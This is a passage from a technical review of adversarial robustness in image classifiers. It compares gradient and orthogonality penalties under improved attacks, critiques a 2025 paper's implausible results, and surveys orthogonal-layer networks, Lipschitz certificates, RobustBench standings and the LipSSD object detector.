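It is hard to separate the effect of a penalty from the rest of the training recipe by re-testing published networks. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) trained the same 28-layer wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 in seven ways. They used the basic orthogonality penalty, without the weighted averages of Parseval networks. They also describe the Jacobian penalty, but in training they used the squared gradient of the loss instead.

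They identified three reasons why ordinary attacks can fail on networks that nobody designed to resist them, and changed the attacks accordingly.

When a network is very confident in the correct answer, the loss is almost zero, which can make FGSM fail. In a small network trained without any penalty, the correct class's score exceeded the next highest by 18.7 on average where FGSM failed and by 7.2 where it succeeded. Lee and Chandrakasan addressed this by aiming the attack at the second most likely class, for which the loss is large.

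A perturbation also switches some ReLU units on or off, so the gradient at the original picture describes a slightly different network from the one that processes the attacked picture. In the small network, an FGSM attack at 8/255 switched 7.7% of the ReLU units. It also changed 20.6% of the choices in max pooling, a layer that passes on only the largest signal in each small area. The re-test replaced these layers with smooth substitutes on the backward pass only, as Athalye and colleagues did.

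Some networks simply take more steps to attack. A network trained with weight decay that grew tenfold every 40 epochs had 7.11% accuracy after five PGD steps, compared with 0.12% for an unpenalised network, but its accuracy fell below 0.1% after 100 steps. The improved attack starts along an estimate of the direction of greatest curvature to find adversarial examples sooner.

The table gives accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Each PGD run computes nine gradients, and the ordinary version has five random starts to match the improved version's five attempts.

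| Training | Clean | FGSM, ordinary | FGSM, improved | PGD, ordinary | PGD, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 91.65% | 21.90% | 5.94% | 0.02% | 0% |
| Weight decay | 93.64% | 31.47% | 20.31% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Growing weight decay | 91.52% | 47.83% | 36.46% | 1.85% | 0.63% |
| Spectral norm fixed at 1 | 87.34% | 31.50% | 9.86% | 7.50% | 2.25% |
| Orthogonality penalty | 93.47% | 27.19% | 13.25% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
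| Gradient-norm penalty | 89.75% | 24.93% | 23.18% | 12.80% | 12.79% |
| Adversarial | 82.67% | 67.62% | 66.46% | 65.58% | 64.82% |

The orthogonality penalty appears to add 5 points of robustness and to beat the gradient-norm penalty under ordinary FGSM, but it adds nothing under PGD. This is strong evidence that the one-step results for Parseval networks don't show robustness, although the full Parseval method might have done better.

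Batch normalisation may be part of the reason the orthogonality penalty protects so little, as Tsuzuku and colleagues' analysis would suggest. In a small network without batch normalisation, accuracy under improved PGD was 5.21% with the orthogonality penalty and 1.58% with no penalty. When Lee and Chandrakasan added batch normalisation to that network, accuracy fell to 0.06% with the penalty and 0.07% without it.

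Accuracy with the gradient-norm penalty was nearly the same under the ordinary and improved attacks, so the penalty's robustness was not an effect of masking. That robustness was still small, with only 0.25% accuracy under improved PGD at 8/255, compared with 45.80% for adversarial training. Finlay and Oberman had reached 41.3% at the same perturbation size with the ℓ1 version of the penalty. Lee and Chandrakasan used the ℓ2 version at a single strength, so their result is a poor guide to what a well-tuned penalty can do.

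A weak attack can rank networks' robustness in the wrong order. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, ordinary PGD left the unpenalised network with 21.47% accuracy and the one with the gradient-norm penalty with 19.55%. Improved PGD reduced the unpenalised network to 0.01% and the penalised one to 19.51%. A researcher who used only ordinary PGD would have concluded that the penalty slightly reduced robustness.

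The gradient-norm penalty did less well on TinyImageNet, a set of smaller pictures in 200 classes, where Lee and Chandrakasan trained a 50-layer network with two much weaker versions of it. At 2/255, the improved attack cut accuracy from 12.94% to 6.68% with the weaker of the two and from 14.52% to 8.66% with the stronger. The unpenalised network fell from 8.50% to 5.30%, so the weaker penalty's apparent advantage shrank from 4.4 points to 1.4.

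The attack used only nine gradients per run, and the study did not use AutoAttack, so even the accuracies under the improved attack are upper limits on the networks' true robustness. For networks trained for provable robustness, these limits were fairly tight. One CIFAR-10 network kept 22.86% accuracy under improved PGD at 8/255, and a separate method had proved that at least 22.40% of the images were safe from any attack of that size.

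### Accuracy drops of zero in a 2025 study

Pham, Ho and Doan (2025), in *Regularized Adversarial Training for Robust CNN Image Classification*, reported that adding penalties to adversarial training could reduce the accuracy drop under PGD (accuracy on clean pictures minus accuracy on attacked ones) to 0%. One method adds ordinary weight decay, which they call weight regularisation and which is unrelated to orthogonality. Another penalises the squared input gradient at the attacked picture. A third trains on four attacks at once and adds either penalty.

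They set the budget to 0.1, or 25.5/255, which is more than three times the usual one. Besides FGSM and PGD, they used the Carlini–Wagner attack and BIM, the basic iterative method, which is essentially PGD without a random start. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 they report:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | BIM | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.13% | 61.25% | 43.75% | 47.82% | 84.11% |
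| Adversarial, weight decay | 87.81% | 18.44% | 87.50% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, gradient penalty | 9.38% | 9.38% | 9.38% | 9.38% | 9.38% |
| Four attacks with a penalty | 83.75% | 41.56% | 83.75% | 21.25% | 68.75% |

The weight-decay network's robust accuracy cannot be 87.50%, as measured with the 100-step attack, because FGSM reduced its accuracy to 18.44% in one step at the same budget. The first of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs is a one-step attack that beats an iterative one.

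The attack was weak even against undefended networks. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks fall to about 0% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, but the undefended network in this test kept 43.75% at a budget three times as large. On MNIST, an undefended AlexNet lost no accuracy under PGD. One possible cause is that Pham and colleagues' formula for making PGD examples during training takes a single step of 2/255. If their test code did the same, the attack used less than a twelfth of its budget.

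A simpler explanation for the gradient-penalty results is that 9.38% accuracy on ten classes is no better than guessing, so an attack had no meaningful accuracy to reduce. This happened to five of the six networks on each of the three datasets. The exception on CIFAR-10, a DenseNet-121, had 75.00% accuracy both on clean pictures and under PGD, but 18.12% under FGSM and 8.75% under BIM.

Pham and colleagues suggest that the collapsed networks could serve as detectors of adversarial inputs, because they expect the networks to have low confidence on attacked pictures, but they did not test detection. In these figures, the collapsed networks were equally inaccurate on clean and attacked pictures, which gives no reason to expect that the networks could distinguish them.

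The Carlini–Wagner results show another of the warning signs. As the paper formulates it, this attack keeps the perturbation small but sets no fixed limit on its size, so it should eventually succeed on every image. Yet on MNIST, the ResNet-50 with weight decay kept 98.75% accuracy against it.

The paper's reported results are also inconsistent. Its comparison with other defences lists the weight-decay ResNet-50 at 93.13% accuracy under PGD and 91.50% under Carlini–Wagner, but its main results list 87.50% and 0%. The defended networks' accuracies are all consistent with a test on only 320 images, although the CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000. Pham and colleagues ran neither AutoAttack nor any gradient-free attack. The zero drops in accuracy they report are therefore not evidence that either penalty improves adversarial training.

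### Where the penalties stand on RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests robust networks with AutoAttack and lowers a score when someone finds a stronger attack. For example, the score for k-winners-take-all fell from 18.50% to 7.40% after an evaluation using Square Attack with 30 restarts. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable test.

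The standings for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 include these entries:

| Position | Entry | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best network, with 300 million synthetic training pictures | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 38 | Best network without extra or synthetic pictures | 86.10% | 58.09% |
| 69 | LLR | 86.28% | 52.84% |
| 79 | Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 80 | Andriushchenko and Flammarion's fast adversarial training | 79.84% | 43.93% |
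| 87 | CURE | 83.11% | 38.50% |
| 97 | JARN | 93.79% | 0.26% |

LLR is 21 points behind the best network, but only 5 behind the best one trained without extra images. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from data and network size, which the penalty's designers could not have matched in 2019. Nobody has entered an LLR or CURE network trained with millions of synthetic images, so we can't tell from the leaderboard whether the penalties would still help at that scale.

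Andriushchenko and Flammarion's entry uses GradAlign. Of GradAlign, LLR and CURE, only CURE uses neither FGSM examples nor a PGD-like search in training, and it has the lowest accuracy. Parseval networks and the other orthogonality methods described above have no entries.

The newest entries in this table date from 2024, but recent work still takes its reference networks from the leaderboard. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing tool that checks for masking before running the main attacks, uses ten of the CIFAR-10 networks, with accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69%. CURE would rank below all ten. In *VanillaBench* (2026), which measures how much clean accuracy robust networks lose, the CIFAR-10 networks range from 27% to 64% under AutoAttack, and both CURE and LLR would fall within that range.

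The CIFAR-10 standings also leave out the best result for a gradient-norm penalty, which Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues obtained on ImageNet with smooth activations.

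## Certified accuracy of networks with orthogonal layers

An orthogonality penalty only pushes weight matrices towards orthogonality, so the network's Lipschitz constant has to be computed after training. The certified radius is inversely proportional to that constant, and spectral norms slightly above 1 compound with depth. If each of 30 layers has a spectral norm of 1.05, the product is 1.05³⁰, or about 4.3. An image with a margin of 1 then has a certified radius of 0.16, compared with 0.71 if every norm were exactly 1.

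Computing the spectral norm can also introduce errors. The power method, which is usually used, repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and Wᵀ until it points in the direction that W stretches most. Brau and colleagues warn that the estimate approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. If a matrix has singular values of 1.05 and 1, and the starting vector is an equal mix of the two directions, the method gives 1.037 after five rounds. For 30 such layers, the product of the estimated norms is 2.9 instead of 4.3, which inflates every certified radius by 47%. Gram iteration avoids this error because it bounds the norm from above instead.

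### Layers that are orthogonal by construction

Researchers first used penalties, as in Parseval networks, but soon moved to layers whose weight matrices are always orthogonal. Most such layers learn an unrestricted matrix θ and use a fixed formula to turn it into an orthogonal matrix W. Gradient descent can then change θ freely, but every training step has to evaluate the formula and differentiate through it. After training, W can usually be computed once and stored.

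Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025), in *Orthogonium*, describe a software library that offers several of these formulas:

- Iterative projection, or the Björck method, repeats the Parseval update, with β = 0.5, until it converges. If θ is first divided by its spectral norm, 12 to 25 rounds are enough.
- The Cholesky method factors θθᵀ into LLᵀ, where L is lower triangular, and sets W = L⁻¹θ. The work grows with the cube of the matrix size, but standard software does it quickly.
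- The Cayley transform forms A = θ − θᵀ and sets W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. It requires a matrix inversion.
- The matrix exponential uses the same A and sets W = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, which a computer has to cut off somewhere.

The matrix A with rows (0, a) and (−a, 0) shows how the Cayley transform and the exponential behave. With a = 1, the Cayley transform gives an exact quarter turn. The exponential gives a rotation of 57 degrees, but cutting its series off after A² leaves a matrix that stretches every vector by a factor of 1.12. With a = 0.01, the same cut-off changes lengths by only about one part in a billion. The Cayley transform cannot produce a half turn for any finite a. Luo and colleagues give the general rule that it cannot produce any orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1.

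Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use a reflection instead:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V is a tall, thin matrix. W reverses every vector that is a combination of V's columns and leaves perpendicular vectors alone, so it changes no lengths. The formula needs no iteration and inverts only a small matrix. A single layer of this kind cannot represent every orthogonal matrix, because W is always symmetric.

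*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) updates the orthogonal weight matrix W directly instead of computing it from a formula. The optimiser starts from an orthogonal matrix and multiplies it at each step by the exponential of a small matrix A with Aᵀ = −A, which keeps the result orthogonal. Large networks need low learning rates, around 0.001, so A stays small and a few terms of the power series approximate the exponential well enough. Each update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications. Once per pass through the data, the method replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix to remove accumulated errors.

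### Orthogonal convolutions

These formulas do not carry over directly to convolutions, because an orthogonal kernel does not make an orthogonal convolution. If the image wraps around at its edges, a convolution multiplies each frequency in the image by its own factor. With several channels, each factor becomes a small matrix.

One way to make a convolution exactly orthogonal is to take the Fourier transform of the image, apply the Cayley transform or another formula to the matrix at each frequency, and transform back. Each filter then becomes as large as the image, and the calculations use complex numbers, so the method requires a lot of computation for large images.

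Block convolution orthogonal parameterisation (BCOP) builds an orthogonal convolution from filters two pixels wide or tall. For each filter, a projection matrix splits the signal at every pixel into two perpendicular parts. The filter leaves one part in place and takes the other from the neighbouring pixel, so it doesn't amplify the signal. BCOP combines these horizontal and vertical filters with one orthogonal mixing of the channels to form a single kernel. A 3×3 kernel takes two horizontal filters, two vertical filters and one mixing. The finished layer runs as an ordinary convolution, but BCOP has too few parameters to produce every orthogonal convolution.

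Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) extends the matrix exponential to convolutions. The original version applies the exponential's power series to each image, so a single layer runs several convolutions, even after training.

Most of these methods handle strides poorly. Image networks often shrink the picture by moving a filter two pixels at a time. Earlier orthogonal layers imitated this by folding each 2×2 block of pixels into extra channels, which quadruples the number of input channels. The computation needed for orthogonalisation grows with the cube of the number of channels, so it increases by a factor of up to 64.

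*An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* avoids the folding by merging a BCOP kernel with a second kernel whose width equals the stride. The windows of the second kernel do not overlap, so it is enough to make its reshaped matrix orthogonal. The method also handles dilated filters, which skip pixels, and grouped filters, which each use only some of the channels. Training on ImageNet took about 10% longer than with unconstrained layers.

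Hu and colleagues use no learned spatial filters in their network, LipNeXt. An orthogonal convolution with a single channel has only one non-zero weight, so it can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel, with a sixteenth of all channels moving in each of four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

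### Why all the singular values should be 1

Dividing a layer's matrix W by its spectral norm also keeps the layer from amplifying anything, and it takes less computation than making W orthogonal. This caps the largest singular value at 1 but lets the others be much smaller. During training, backpropagation multiplies the derivatives by Wᵀ at each layer. If they lie along directions with a singular value of 0.8, 30 layers shrink them to about a thousandth of their original length, and the early layers hardly learn. A square orthogonal matrix avoids this because it leaves their length unchanged.

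Small singular values also weaken the certificate. They shrink the differences between images in the forward pass, which reduces the margins, while the bound on the Lipschitz constant stays at 1. The certified radius can then be tiny even if the class boundary is far away.

Activation functions can also shrink the gradient. A ReLU turns the pair (3, −2) into (3, 0), and no derivative passes back through the second unit. Networks with orthogonal layers often use MaxMin instead, which outputs the larger number of each pair followed by the smaller. Because it only reorders the numbers, it preserves the length of the vector and of the gradient passed back through it.

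Training seems to push layers towards orthogonality. The rescaling in almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) guarantees only a spectral norm of at most 1, but Hu and colleagues report that these layers end up nearly orthogonal when the training loss rewards large certified margins.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The usual ℓ2 radii for CIFAR-10 are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. In the table, BRONet is Lai and colleagues' network of reflection layers. LiResNet has unconstrained layers, and its training loss penalises a power-method estimate of the Lipschitz constant. "Generated" means training also used pictures from an image generator.

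| Network | Parameters | Generated | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | No | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC | 27 million | No | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | No | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
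| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Adding generated pictures to the training data affects certified accuracy more than the choice of layer does. It raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt by 6.0 points at the smallest radius and 11.6 at the largest. Without generated pictures, the larger LipNeXt certified fewer pictures than the smaller one at 72/255 and 108/255, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. However, Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% of certified accuracy, so further gains require rapidly growing amounts of data.

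To isolate the effect of the layers, Lai and colleagues swapped seven types into the same network and trained each version with generated images. Certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. The reflection layer did best, but LiResNet's unconstrained layers reached 78.1%. A penalty can therefore support competitive certificates if it acts on an estimate of the Lipschitz constant and the loss also rewards large margins. The certificates are valid only if that estimate is sound.

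### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

The certified share is much smaller on ImageNet:

| Network | Parameters | Generated pictures | ℓ2 radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | None | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 2 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | None | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | None | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
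| LipNeXt | 2 billion | None | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt set the record for certified accuracy at both radii, but its size explains part of its lead. At 36/255, it beat the BRONet trained with generated images by only 0.5 points, with about 23 times as many parameters. At radius 1, it was about 40 times as large as LiResNet. Hu and colleagues also trained a separate network for each radius, and the one for the larger radius lost 16 points of clean accuracy.

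LipNeXt's more important advance may be its speed. A version with one billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight graphics processors, while BRONet, with 86 million parameters, took 10.5 minutes. BRONet's Fourier transforms require high-precision complex numbers, whereas LipNeXt uses only shifts and matrix multiplications, which run well at low precision.

Radius 1 is a standard radius for testing randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image. Smoothing needs thousands of passes through the network for each image, and its certificate has a small chance of being wrong, whereas a Lipschitz certificate needs one pass and is deterministic.

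### Why certified and attack-tested figures are hard to compare

LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 81.7% on CIFAR-10 is not directly comparable with the 73.71% that the leading RobustBench network keeps under AutoAttack, because the attackers have very different budgets. The certificate covers ℓ2 changes of up to 36/255, or 0.14, while the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 used with AutoAttack allows ℓ2 changes of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, about twelve times as large. The certificate does cover some changes that the ℓ∞ budget forbids, such as shifting one colour value of one pixel by 36 levels.

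If an attacker spreads an ℓ2 change of 0.14 evenly across the picture, each number moves by only 0.65 of a level on the 0–255 scale. A certificate at this radius therefore doesn't cover a picture in which every number has moved by one level. At a radius of 108/255, the even change is just under two levels. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, an ℓ2 radius of 1 allows an even change of about 0.66 levels, while an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to about 6.1.

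The 81.7% is also a lower limit on true robust accuracy, if the calculation is sound, while the 73.71% is an upper limit. A fair comparison would test both networks at the same perturbation budget in the same norm.

### Errors in the code

A certificate is a theorem about exact numbers, and the program that computes it can violate the theorem's assumptions. Boissin and colleagues tested the layers in their library by writing out the full matrix of each convolution for 8×8 images and computing its singular values. For activation functions, they computed the Jacobian at random inputs.

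The tests uncovered an error in the published code for HouseHolder, an activation function that reflects pairs of signals. A missing factor of 1/√2 gave it a Lipschitz constant of √2 instead of 1. Ten such activations in a row would raise the upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant to 32, so a certificate that assumed a constant of 1 would be invalid. The researchers also found that the proofs for SOC assume images that wrap around at the edges, while its code pads them with zeros. They say the effect on the Lipschitz constant is hard to determine.

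Even the corrected layers are orthogonal only within a tolerance of 0.0001 to 0.005, depending on the method. If the Lipschitz constant of each of 30 layers exceeded 1 by 0.0001, the network's Lipschitz constant would increase by 0.3%. An excess of 0.005 per layer would increase it by 16%.

Approximations inside the layers cause similar problems. Lai and colleagues note that truncating SOC's series can leave a layer that amplifies its input. They also found that LOT, which approximates a matrix square root, lost orthogonality when training started from a common type of random weights. Brau and colleagues raise a related concern about LipNeXt, which trains in low precision, so whether the Lipschitz constant is valid depends on rounding throughout the process.

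The most serious case that Brau and colleagues describe involves GloRo, a method that trains a network to abstain when it cannot certify an answer. Other researchers found flaws in GloRo's reference code that an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance.

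### Object detection

Orthogonal layers can also be useful where no certificate is available. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) built them into SSD, a network that draws boxes around the objects in a picture. It kept all the singular values close to 1, for the reasons above, and replaced ReLU with an activation that sorts its inputs.

LipSSD gives no guarantee. The part that predicts the boxes is unconstrained, because it is unclear how well Lipschitz networks can predict numbers such as coordinates. The final step, which discards overlapping boxes, also makes certification difficult. Lébé and colleagues instead tested the detector with gradient-based attacks. The table shows mean average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. The classification attack is designed to change the labels, and the vanishing attack to make the detector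 miss objects.

| Pictures and ℓ2 budget | Detector | Clean | Classification attack | Vanishing attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, everyday objects, 3 | SSD | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Pascal VOC, everyday objects, 3 | LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6 | 37.4 |
| KITTI, road scenes, 1 | SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 32.7 |
| KITTI, road scenes, 1 | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 75.9 |
| LARD, airport runways, 1 | SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 16.0 |
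| LARD, airport runways, 1 | LipSSD | 94.8 | 22.4 | 47.7 |

On road scenes and runways, LipSSD was far more robust and lost little performance on clean images, but the attacks were very small. The images measured 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, so a budget of 1, spread evenly, changes each colour value by about a seventh of one level. On the more varied Pascal VOC images, the constraint lowered precision on clean images by 22 points.

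Lébé and colleagues also combined adversarial training with a less constrained version of LipSSD. At a budget of 5 on Pascal VOC, the combination did slightly worse than adversarial training alone against the two attacks used in training, but better against the other four. Against an attack that changes labels, the score rose from 38.4 to 53.7. Training LipSSD takes about twice as long as training SSD, but the finished detector runs at the same speed.

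### Lost accuracy and flexibility

The main objection to these networks is that they lose too much accuracy. LipNeXt's best clean accuracy on ImageNet is 57.0%, while Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' transformer reached 77.78% with a gradient-norm penalty. Lai and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. They prove that a small Lipschitz constant limits the ability of a family of networks to fit arbitrary labels, and that a family limited in this way cannot achieve large margins on all its training pictures.

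The theorem shows the direction of the effect on fitting labels but gives no useful estimate of its size. Its bound on the ability to fit labels is proportional to the average ℓ2 norm of the images, which is about 28 for CIFAR-10 if pixel values are typically around 0.5. The loss it is meant to bound lies between 0 and 1, so at ordinary margins the bound is too loose to exclude any possible value of the loss.

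In principle, the constraint does not exclude any two-class classifier, because the distance to the boundary between the classes, counted as negative on one side, is a score with a Lipschitz constant of 1 that gives the same answers as the classifier. The two-pixel classifier's score, divided by 5, is an example. Brau and colleagues add that some networks built from constrained layers can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1, though researchers have proved this only for networks with a single output.

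Such a function is still difficult to find by training. Lai and colleagues therefore use a loss that gives less weight to pictures that already have a large margin, which leaves more capacity for the others. On ImageNet without generated pictures, this loss raised BRONet's certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 17.5% to 19.6% and its clean accuracy from 48.8% to 49.3%. On CIFAR-10, it lowered certified accuracy at the same radius from 43.0% to 42.5%.

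Larger networks also help. According to the 2025 work on adaptive orthogonal convolution, networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 lacked the usual steady gains from scale. LipNeXt has since improved with scale, at least with width. On 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, increasing its width from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, but doubling its depth from 64 to 128 layers made no difference.

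Networks with orthogonal layers are still less flexible than ordinary ones. Adaptive orthogonal convolution restored strides and other standard features, but designers still have to replace batch normalisation and ordinary residual connections. They also cannot start from the many pretrained networks with unconstrained weights, and Lébé and colleagues suspect that this lowers clean accuracy. Researchers have designed versions of self-attention with a finite Lipschitz constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.
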